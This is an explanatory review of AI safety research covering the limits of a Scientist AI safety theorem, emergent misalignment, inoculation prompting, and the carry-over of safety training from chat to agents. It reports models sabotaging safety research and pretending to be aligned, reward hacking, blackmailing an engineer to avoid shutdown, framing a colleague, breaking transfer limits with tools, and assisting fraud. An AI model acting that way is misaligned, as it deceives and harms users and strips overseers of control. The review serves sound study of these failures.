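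Bengio told 80,000 Hours that adding random noise to training is one of the conditions for the guarantee. Noise might make training less likely to accidentally concentrate on a small dangerous group, but Bengio and colleagues say its effect on C_bad still needs theoretical and experimental study.

### Turning generalization into optimization

Many difficulties with generalization arise because the right answers when a model is used may differ from those in training, as with the shadow that meant pneumonia at one hospital and an old scar at another. Bengio and colleagues avoid this by defining the predictor's right answer as the probability that the existing data justify, even for patients at the second hospital. If the data don't show what the shadow means there, the right answer is a probability that reflects that uncertainty.

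The posterior already specifies an answer to every question, so developers can train the predictor on questions about new situations without waiting to see what happens. The posterior is also the theorem's standard for whether a predictor is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues say that this turns generalization into an optimization problem, in which more computing power brings the predictor closer to a fixed target.

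Part of the original problem remains, because developers can't train the network on every question. It has to generalize to new ones, and matching the posterior on the training questions doesn't guarantee matching it on others. The argument for accuracy assumes, without proof, that the predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all the questions users will ask. Even then, it could be overconfident on rare ones.

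The labels raise a similar difficulty because most direct observations come from science, mathematics and computing, while almost everything about people's feelings and intentions comes from communication acts. The predictor therefore has to learn what "X is true" means in areas where it has hardly ever seen a confirmed fact. A guardrail for a mental-health chatbot has to judge claims about feelings and intentions. Bengio and colleagues argue that one consistent meaning explains the data more compactly than several, and that making the model estimate whether each claim is true gives it practice. They treat this as a premise for researchers to test. In the talk that used the Go example, Bengio said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of unobserved statements would drift during training.

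The paper's Appendix A offers a weaker result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. If the predictor approaches the posterior as training continues, and using the posterior behind the guardrail would be safe, then the trained system becomes safe in the limit. This result does not depend on R_shell or C_bad. But it does not guarantee safety at any particular point in training, and training a real system always stops at some point.

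The condition that the posterior itself be safe can fail, because small risks can add up. Suppose each answer raises the log-odds of a disaster by 0.01, which is below the guardrail's threshold. If these increases add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10, taking a probability of one in a million to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues say developers would have to check or assume that this doesn't happen, perhaps by giving the system a total risk budget.

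### What the posterior may get wrong

A predictor could match the posterior perfectly and still cause harm if the posterior underestimates a danger. Suppose that on a simple theory a drug is safe, while a longer theory adds that it harms people with a rare gene. If the longer theory takes 20 more bits to write down, the prior odds against it are about a million to one. If each patient's record favours it by 0.01 bits on average, it needs 2,000 records to reach even odds. After 1,000 records, the posterior still favours the simple theory by 1,024 to 1, so a guardrail that accurately reported the posterior would estimate little risk.

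Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe a related effect: Bayesian learning theory predicts that learning can sometimes favor a simpler, less accurate model over a more accurate but more complex one. They worry that this could lead AI systems to learn simplistic and dangerous alternatives to human values. Theorem 5.26 doesn't protect against this because it uses the posterior to define danger. Bengio and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize the relevant hazards.

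They also discuss a posterior that assigns a high probability to a malicious agent being behind the data. They argue that users could discover this by asking the system for its explanations, and that the guardrail would become more cautious because it would expect the agent to cause harm. The second point is doubtful under anthropic capture. If the supposed agent controls the data that show whether harm has occurred, the posterior could predict that those data will show no harm, whatever else happens.

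Critics of earlier versions of the proposal raised similar doubts. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* accepts the proof of a 2025 result by Bengio and collaborators, which gives an upper bound on the true probability of harm if the correct theory of the world is among those the system considers. But it argues that checking this condition amounts to checking that the system understands the world well enough to be safe, which the result was supposed to establish.

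The 2026 argument for accuracy has a similar condition. Bengio and colleagues defend it on the grounds that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express any known scientific model. This makes it plausible that the list contains a correct theory, but not that a limited amount of data will identify it. Theorem 5.26 doesn't need the condition because it measures danger against the posterior instead of the real world. The objection applies when someone uses the theorem to conclude that people will be safe.

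*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that a system can't work out what causes what from passive data unless it also acts or makes causal assumptions. One reader replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally come before effects and what people say about causes is usually right. The critic answered that such a system would only be indexing human knowledge. The reader's point is stronger than the critic suggests, because records of past experiments contain the results of other people's actions. But the records won't answer some causal questions, and for those the system's safety depends on the posterior remaining uncertain and the guardrail being cautious.

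### Testing the two quantities

Bengio and colleagues concede that neither R_shell nor C_bad is "directly computable in practice". They do propose a way to look for evidence against a small R_shell:

1. Initialize many networks at random and train others, recording the losses in both groups.
2. Find the loss bands where training tends to end up.
3. Search those bands for dangerous predictors, using adversarial methods.

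Finding many dangerous predictors in a narrow band would count against a small R_shell. But researchers would have to interpret the result carefully, because the search deliberately looks for dangerous predictors. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately searched for bad networks and found many that ordinary training avoids. To estimate what fraction of predictors are dangerous, researchers need to know how likely their search was to find each network.

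Finding no dangerous predictors would show much less. Even if researchers could draw 10,000 predictors fairly from a band and none was dangerous, they could only conclude with 95% confidence that the dangerous fraction of the band was below about 3 in 10,000. They would also need a way to recognize a dangerous predictor, but the definition of "dangerous" relies on a comparison with a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments can refute the claim that R_shell is small but can't certify it on their own. Certification would also need a structural argument or calibrated sampling, perhaps with methods that physicists use to estimate how many states a system has at each energy.

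The proposed test for C_bad compares predictors with similar losses to see whether gradients, curvature or other features that affect training can identify a stand-in for the dangerous group. If they can, training might favour that group. This looks like the more practical test, because researchers could build small models with a known harmful flaw and measure whether training makes the flaw more common. Even a good result wouldn't show whether real dangers behave like the chosen flaw.

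The theorem also doesn't cover harm from deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, agents that people build on top of the predictor, or interactions between several predictors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, says that the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small "under clearly stated conditions", and calls the argument a formal case resting on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". This description is fair, but the conditions include the assumption that the fractions are small, which is the claim most in need of proof.

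LawZero's first systems may not meet the theorem's conditions. The proof requires training from random weights, which is expensive for models as large as today's best. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that fine-tuning an existing model towards the Scientist AI objective would lose the guarantee, though it might still make the model more honest. LawZero plans to try fine-tuning, and also to train small models, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, from scratch.

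## Experiments in which narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning an existing model, which LawZero plans to try, can change much more than the behaviour in the training examples. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads to unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025, and Owain Evans, one of the researchers, described the work in Filan's podcast interview *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*.

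### Insecure code

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without warning the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. Asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes chose Hitler and other Nazis. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested something dangerous. About 6% of its answers were misaligned on a set of questions fixed in advance, and about 20% on eight questions that brought out the effect most. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples.

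Comparison models narrowed down the cause. A model trained on secure code, with nearly identical requests, gave misaligned answers at most 1% or 2% of the time. A model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests also rarely gave misaligned answers, so the insecure-code model had not simply lost its safety training. Models passed the original tests when the users in their training data asked for insecure code for educational purposes. The misalignment apparently depended on what supplying the code implied about the assistant, not on the code alone.

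Dubiński, Betley and colleagues qualified that last result in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). They found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational data does give misaligned answers if the test question also mentions an educational purpose. The educational framing had confined the bad behaviour to certain prompts instead of preventing it.

Training on wrong advice can have the same effect as training on bad code. At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found this in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions in each. Correct advice did not produce the effect. Subtly wrong advice produced a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, and among models large enough to answer coherently, the effect generally grew with size. It can be much weaker in open models. At the UK AI Security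 Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found only a small rise in misalignment when they trained the 32-billion-weight version of Olmo on insecure code.

| Model | Training data | Misaligned answers | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 6% | Questions fixed in advance |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | About 20% | Eight selected questions |
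| GPT-4.1 | Insecure code | Roughly 60%, from Evans's memory | The same eight questions |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | 17.7% | 44 questions, stricter grading |
| GPT-4o | Subtly wrong health advice | 61.5% | 44 questions, stricter grading |
| Olmo 32B | Insecure code | Up about 4 percentage points | Average of several tests |

Rows that use different tests are not directly comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the questions, and that models with similar rates can misbehave in quite different ways.

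### Why unrelated behaviour changes

Evans tentatively suggests that training changes the assistant's character. GPT-4o starts out as an assistant that would hardly ever give a user insecure code without saying so. Training can make such code more probable by making the assistant more malicious in general, which also affects its answers on topics unrelated to code, such as dinner guests.

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose the model gives 1% weight to a malicious assistant that supplies insecure code 90% of the time, and 99% weight to a careful one that supplies it 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, each example of insecure code multiplies the odds of the malicious assistant by 0.9/0.05 = 18. After three examples, the odds rise from 1:99 to 5,832:99, or a probability of about 98%. But if the user asks for insecure code to teach a class, both assistants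 supply it equally often, and the odds stay at 1:99.

This explanation also covers cases where the training data contain nothing harmful, which some researchers have called "weird generalization" since late 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. It became somewhat misaligned, while a model trained to express popular tastes did not. Since the data contained no bad behaviour to spread, the model must have been responding to something it associated with those tastes. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on bad examples weakens some of the model's internal features and strengthens others, and that reactivating certain weakened features can restore good behaviour.

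The calculation is too simple because the fine-tuned models don't switch characters completely. GPT-4o trained on insecure code still named Gandhi and Martin Luther King as dinner guests much of the time, and it misbehaved more when a prompt resembled its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) use this pattern to argue against a general evil character. When they instructed models to act evil, the bad answers did not cluster consistently around prompts like those in the training data. This is evidence against a character that takes over everywhere, but not against one that training has tied to particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues interpret their own results in this second way.

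### A shared cause inside the model

A very small change to a network can be enough to produce the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues used a rank-1 adapter, which leaves a layer's weights W alone and adds a correction to its output:

output = Wx + s(a·x)b

Here x is the layer's input, a and b are lists of numbers that training adjusts, and s is a fixed scale. The adapter can change the output only along the direction b, by an amount that depends on the input. For a layer with 5,000 inputs and 5,000 outputs, W has 25 million weights, while the adapter has 10,000 adjustable numbers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment with this kind of adapter in the open model Qwen2.5-14B, but they did not find that the sudden internal shift reported by Turner and colleagues consistently accompanied the bad behaviour.

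Wang and colleagues looked for the cause of the misalignment in GPT-4o by splitting the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features and comparing them before and after fine-tuning. One feature that grew stronger was normally most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" feature to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature's strength also separated every misaligned model in that comparison from every aligned one.

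So a change in one direction can produce harmful answers about medicine, money and politics at once. Any argument that treats such errors as independent, as the calculation for the mental-health chatbot does, will greatly underestimate how often they occur together.

These cases involve more than one misalignment direction. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different bad datasets had very similar misalignment directions, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Li and colleagues confirmed this for datasets in similar formats, but found an average similarity of −0.04 between the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.28%. Harmful errors may therefore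 have several causes, though that is still far fewer than the thousands that an independence assumption implies.

A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would also fit the medical examples, so it is less obvious why training should find a broad change at all. Soligo and colleagues argue that training produces the broad change more easily than the narrow one. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that they also found the broad change reached a lower loss on the narrow data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for alternatives by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run. They found no strong runs that kept better general behaviour at a similar or lower loss. Varying the schedule explores only a small part of the space of possible models, but the evidence so far suggests an inductive bias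 towards the broad change.

In these experiments the broad error lowered the loss, but only because the training data consisted of bad answers. This result matters for the hope that training will correct a predictor's broad errors because they raise its loss.

All of these models were assistants, or became assistants before the tests. Nobody has run such an experiment on a predictor trained as LawZero proposes. Its data would record insecure code as the work of a particular source, so training on it should be less likely to change how the predictor itself answers. But Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o acquired its "toxic persona" during pretraining, and a predictor would learn about the same characters from the same kind of text. Even if the predictor had no character of its own, a mistaken concept could affect its answers to many questions.

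### Misalignment from learned cheating

Companies don't deliberately train their products on insecure code, but ordinary training can lead to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, a coding model might make its program exit before the tests run, so that none can fail.

In 2025, Anthropic told models about possible hacks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents, and trained them in its own coding environments. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models that learned to hack also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. Outsiders could not check this directly because Anthropic's models and training environments are private.

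Golechha and colleagues tried to reproduce it with four open models. Most runs learned to hack, but the misalignment varied by test and model. In one test, an assistant at a trading firm could expand its role by framing a human colleague. Two runs of the 7-billion-weight Olmo that had learned about hacks from synthetic documents framed the colleague 65% and 39% of the time. The same runs gave misaligned answers to the open questions from the original insecure-code study only 2.5% and 3.5% of the time. GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model from OpenAI, became significantly less misaligned in one version of the experiment.

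Jose and Stastny got a clearer result with Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so that it could earn the reward only by cheating. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

Other experiments have found less broad misalignment. A later one trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on more varied coding tasks without telling them about any hacks. Both learned to cheat often but showed almost no broader misalignment, even though both do become misaligned after supervised training on bad examples. Wang and colleagues saw more deception and sabotage of oversight in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems, but it scored 0% on their main misalignment test. Learning to cheat can lead to broader misalignment, but whether it does depends on the model and the details of training, and nobody has yet worked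 out which details matter.

### Prompts that limit the spread

If the harm comes from what a training example implies about the assistant, changing that implication should limit the harm. Inoculation prompting is based on this idea. Developers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then remove the instruction before the model is used.

Tan and colleagues first tried it on harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once the instruction was removed, but often still used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The model still learned each narrow behaviour, but the misalignment spread much less. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors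 in the code also worked, while a similarly worded prompt without that mention did not. By the earlier calculation, the prompt makes the bad examples unsurprising, so they put little pressure on the model to change.

Telling a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable has had mixed results. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, it kept the model's misalignment close to that of models that never hacked, as Anthropic had also found. Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit, and on two of their tests, models trained with such prompts showed the most misaligned behaviour. Their comparison was weak because they used a small model and only one run per prompt, whereas Jose and Stastny used five runs per condition.

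Jose and Stastny also tried to get the same protection without controlling the prompts. Before the reward-hacking stage, they trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a helpful way to expose flaws. The model's answers about hacking were then favourable, even under hostile questioning, but they were a poor predictor of how it would generalize. After it learned to hack, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

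A different set of documents did work as intended. About 19,000 of them described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model that read these and then learned to hack gave more consequence-based answers to ethical questions, whereas hacking alone had made no real difference. Jose and Stastny suggest that creating a new association is easier than breaking an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character that a model learns in pretraining. They tested only one model, and a larger set of documents might work better.

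Even when these methods seem to work, some prompts may still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a prompt about being bored on a road trip was changed to mention a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. The rate was 25% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training data.

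Inoculation prompts can create cues that trigger bad behaviour too. With three datasets, including one designed to give the model Hitler's persona, inoculated models passed the usual tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction in form, even if it meant the opposite. Training on the model's own outputs, or including written reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a removable set of weights that supplies the unwanted trait during training. The simplest version strongly suppressed the trait, but the model also learned less of what its developers wanted.

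### Good behaviour can spread too

Wang and colleagues used 120 examples of secure code to retrain a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Its rate of misaligned answers fell from 17.7% to 0.1%. Retraining it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the original problem had nothing to do with health. Training in one domain can evidently improve a model's behaviour in others as well as worsen it.

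Some people, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, saw emergent misalignment as good news, because if models learn a general distinction between good and evil, a little training might move them towards good. Evans told Qureshi in a later interview that narrow training on good behaviour may produce a broader "emergent alignment". But he was wary of relying on this when he spoke to Filan, because models often generalize in ways nobody expects.

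Some recoveries are also less impressive than they look. Rao and colleagues restored good behaviour in Qwen with 40 examples of sound financial advice, but noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared. Dubiński and colleagues gave models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but code-related cues still brought out misaligned answers.

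### What researchers predicted and what surprised them

Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that narrow training can change behaviour broadly. They were testing whether models can describe their own behaviour, and a model trained to write insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned. To see whether it was, Betley began asking it unrelated questions. Before publishing, the team asked AI researchers what such experiments would find, and the researchers did not predict the result. Later surprises include documents that made reward-hacking models worse and cues that still triggered bad behaviour after repairs that appeared successful.

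Researchers have since made some successful predictions. If inoculation works because of what a prompt means to the model, a prompt should start to work once the model learns its meaning. Tan and colleagues taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and Bob with Spanish. Prompts that relied on such associations limited the spread of the trait only after the model had learned them.

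Li and colleagues predicted where misalignment would appear. Before any harmful training, they recorded a model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. After training, closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers. The average rank correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. This figure probably overstates how well the method would predict a single answer, because they grouped up to 20 prompts together and reported results from the best-performing layer of the network. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a few random tokens to a question, which could change the harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100. A direction fitted to the models' earlier answers did better, but fitting it requires a model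 that is already misaligned.

The most precise forecasts come from Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*. They trained five open models to give unsafe advice on one topic, or to flatter users, and measured how often the behaviour appeared on other topics. For each pair of topics, the results fell close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

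The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice on the new topic about 31% of the time. A model that gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time would give unsafe advice on the new topic about 54% of the time.

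The slope β barely changed with the usual training settings, so developers couldn't use those settings to reduce the spread without also weakening what the model learned. Updating only the last few layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice, but not for flattery. When Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to four models and used it to predict the fifth, the line typically explained 94% of the variation in flattery and 67% in unsafe advice. Some models departed from the pattern. In one case, Olmo's slope was 0.16, while the others ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

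These forecasts are useful for checking a new model on familiar topics. But researchers can fit the line only after testing other models on both topics, so they can't use it to predict how a model will behave on inputs too dangerous to test.

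## Whether safety training carries over from conversation to autonomous tasks

Mukherjee and colleagues forecast a model's answers on a new topic. Developers also give the same models tools and let them work alone on long tasks, so developers need to know whether a model that gives good answers will also act well.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, approach this through tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Anyone who treats the answers as evidence about agents makes two assumptions:

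- **Scaffold-generalization.** The model's answers match its behaviour in real situations once it works as an agent inside a scaffold.
- **Situation-generalization.** The model's behaviour in some real situations is a good guide to its behaviour in others.

Safety training also assumes that good behaviour carries over to new situations and to scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and act autonomously. Developers reward good behaviour in some settings and hope to see it in the rest. Goal misgeneralization is a failure to carry over to new situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young think researchers have neglected the assumption about scaffolds.

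They give an example of how different the two settings are. A model answering a questionnaire might read that its company will replace it tomorrow, that it could secretly copy itself, and that it must now answer yes or no. A real agent in that position would receive a stream of office data: messages about lunch, a fire-safety policy, a cheerful email about tomorrow's new model and a folder of deployment files. None of this would point out that there is a choice to make. The agent also acts through a series of commands, each of which may look harmless, and it sees the result of each one before choosing the next. The scaffold prompts it to plan and stores notes for later.

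Longer tasks give a model more chances to cause harm, even if its behaviour carries over perfectly from conversation. Suppose a model makes a harmful choice once in 1,000 responses. If these choices are independent, the chance of at least one in a 200-step task is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. If they share a cause, they would be concentrated in fewer tasks, but each affected task would contain more of them.

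### Refusals that hold only in chat

Early evidence came from testing agents on requests that chat models had learned to refuse. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested agents with simulated tools on 110 malicious tasks, such as finding a passport forger on the dark web and emailing an order. Many leading models carried out a large number of them without any jailbreak. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 harmful behaviours in a web browser and found that models that refused as chatbots did not refuse as agents. After people reworded the requests, an agent built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of the 100, and one built on o1-preview attempted 63. These two figures include the effect of the rewording, so they overstate the effect of the browser alone.

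A cleaner comparison keeps the prompt fixed and changes only whether the model has tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) makes this comparison using a simulated bank that capped transfers at $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger sums. In one example, the user asked to move $2,000 as an "internal correction". The model refused and cited the limit when it had no tools, but made two $1,000 transfers when it had them.

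Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules in text. With tools, it broke them or tried to in 63% of ordinary cases, 85% of cases that presented the transfer as an internal adjustment, and 12% of emergencies. The difference between text and tools was less consistent for Mistral 7B, which followed the rules in every ordinary case even with tools and chose to break them in 18% of emergencies in both settings. The test covers two older open models on one banking task, and it compares advice with actions, which are not quite the same thing. A model without tools also couldn't have moved the money, so it gives up nothing by refusing.

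A model can refuse a request in its text and still make the forbidden tool call in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (2026) measures how often this happens. It also cites Xu and colleagues, who found that models' words and deeds disagreed over 30% of the time in text-only scenarios, so part of the problem doesn't depend on tools.

Li and Zhao argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) that refusal training is the wrong kind of method for agents. A recipe for a poison is harmful as text, so a model can learn to recognize it. Whether deleting a record is harmful depends on who owns the record and what the user has authorized, and the request may not include this information. They conclude that developers can't train this kind of safety into a model's weights and must enforce it from outside. They are right that training can't give a model information about permissions it has never seen.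 But training can teach a model to check before it acts, and in several experiments it has changed agents' behaviour considerably.

### Safety training given to agents directly

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, mostly studied legitimate requests that an agent could carry out dangerously. For example, a user whose disk is almost full might ask an agent to delete as much as possible, and the agent should work out that it should keep important files. All 19 open models tested scored poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of gathering information, even though their developers had certainly given some of them safety training.

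Plaut then trained four of the models for safety on such tasks, and afterwards for helpfulness. Earlier work on chat models suggested that the second stage would undo much of the first. Plaut measured how much survived:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness training only) ÷ (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

Plaut found that 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after training for both safety and helpfulness. For example, if a model scored 1.0 after helpfulness training alone and 2.0 after safety training alone, it would score 1.84 after both. The tests used tasks that were not in the training data and a different AI judge from the one that had rated the training examples.

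So the developers' safety training may have carried over poorly to these tasks, while training on similar tasks lasted. Safer models were consistently less helpful, even when Plaut trained for safety and helpfulness at once. The training data contained responses that were both safe and helpful, such as looking up the facts and then offering the user clear options, but the models did not learn to prefer them.

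### Repairs that worked only in chat

A model can improve in conversation without improving as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report a result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, who applied ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. This is more informative than a comparison between two models because both results came from the same weights. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that nobody yet knows how large this gap usually is.

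Anthropic had a similar experience with a commercial product. In its best-known test, a model working as a company's email agent learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Agents from all the leading developers sometimes resorted to blackmail, in up to 96% of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models did this. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but further reinforcement learning made the models behave better. They now think the main cause was that the vast majority of the safety training was chat without tools. In their view, a model in a situation its safety training didn't cover falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a lot of science fiction about dangerous AIs. In support of this, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a related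 scenario when the AI in it wasn't named Claude.

Although blackmail has been fixed, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents.

### Where chat training did carry over

One possible remedy is to train on situations like the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI agent could reach its goal by unethical means, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent declined to do so. This helped surprisingly little, but training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons worked far better.

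The researchers got the same benefit from 3 million tokens of ordinary conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, as from 85 million tokens of the agent dilemmas. The assistant in the conversations has no tools and nothing at stake, yet the resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The benefit depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

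In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) taught models the reasons for the intended behaviour before training them on the behaviour itself. They did this through midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, using synthetic documents about a specification, which describes how the model should behave and why.

In a first experiment, one copy of Llama 3.1-8B was trained on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. The first went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The cheese examples fitted both values, so the earlier documents determined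 which one each model learned.

The same method reduced misbehaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test, although the fine-tuning used only single chat exchanges. Li and colleagues compared the method with fine-tuning on chat examples that included written reasoning about the specification. The table gives average misalignment rates, which can be compared within each model but not between the Claude and Qwen rows.

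| Model | Added training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Agent dilemmas, good actions | 22% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Agent dilemmas, good actions with reasons | 22% | About 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chat advice with reasons | 22% | About 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat examples with written reasoning | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Specification documents, then chat examples | 68% | 5% |
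| Qwen3-32B | Chat examples with written reasoning | 54% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | Specification documents, then chat examples | 54% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the chat examples came close to this result alone. But Qwen3 matched it without the documents when trained on enough chat examples that included written reasoning. The content of the specification also mattered. Models trained on bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time. Explaining the values behind the rules cut the rate to 2%, while adding more detailed rules instead, for the same total length, cut it to 12%.

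Google DeepMind got broadly similar results with Gemini 3 Flash. After fine-tuning on single exchanges in which it gave difficult advice, the model improved on all four safety tests, two of which involved tools and two of which involved long adversarial conversations. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, but only after weeks of failed attempts. Early models could list the intended traits well before they reliably showed them. After training on one dataset with many sensible requests for clarification, the model asked for clarification even when a user asked what 1 + 1 is.

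These results are the best reasons for optimism about transfer. Good behaviour carried over from chat to agentic tasks, a real change in setting, in models from several families, and the effect was sometimes large. But the successes depended on people who had agentic tests, saw the first attempts fail, and tried again.

### Whether the effect lasts

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a much less encouraging experiment, which started with three copies of a model similar to o4-mini. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, describing AIs that chose well in difficult situations. Another was trained on the same number of documents about AIs that chose badly, and the third on neither set. All three then received reasoning training, with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code but no safety training.

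On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the copies scored in the expected order. An earlier study by Tice and colleagues had found scores on such questions of about 75% after aligned training and 60% after misaligned training, and OpenAI's gap was smaller. On five of seven chat tests, the aligned and misaligned copies scored about the same. Of the other two, the aligned copy did better on blackmail and the misaligned copy on concern for human welfare. Both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither set of documents, perhaps because training on documents about AI misbehaviour of either kind made the issue more prominent. On agentic tests, such as impossible coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

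Kutasov and colleagues found, by contrast, that the benefits of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But unlike OpenAI's, their reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI also used stories about AIs in general, with no specification and no later examples of good conduct, which Li and colleagues had found necessary. The two results are compatible, and together they suggest that early documents affect what a model learns from later safety training more than they protect it when such training is absent.

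Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how many conflicting examples in the later data it takes to undo the effect. Their models assigned crews to trading ships, either by an invented charter of fair rules or by lowest price. After 190 million tokens of midtraining about the charter, they fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 assignments where the two methods gave the same answer. On assignments where the methods gave different answers, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured the lowest price, that figure fell to 13%.

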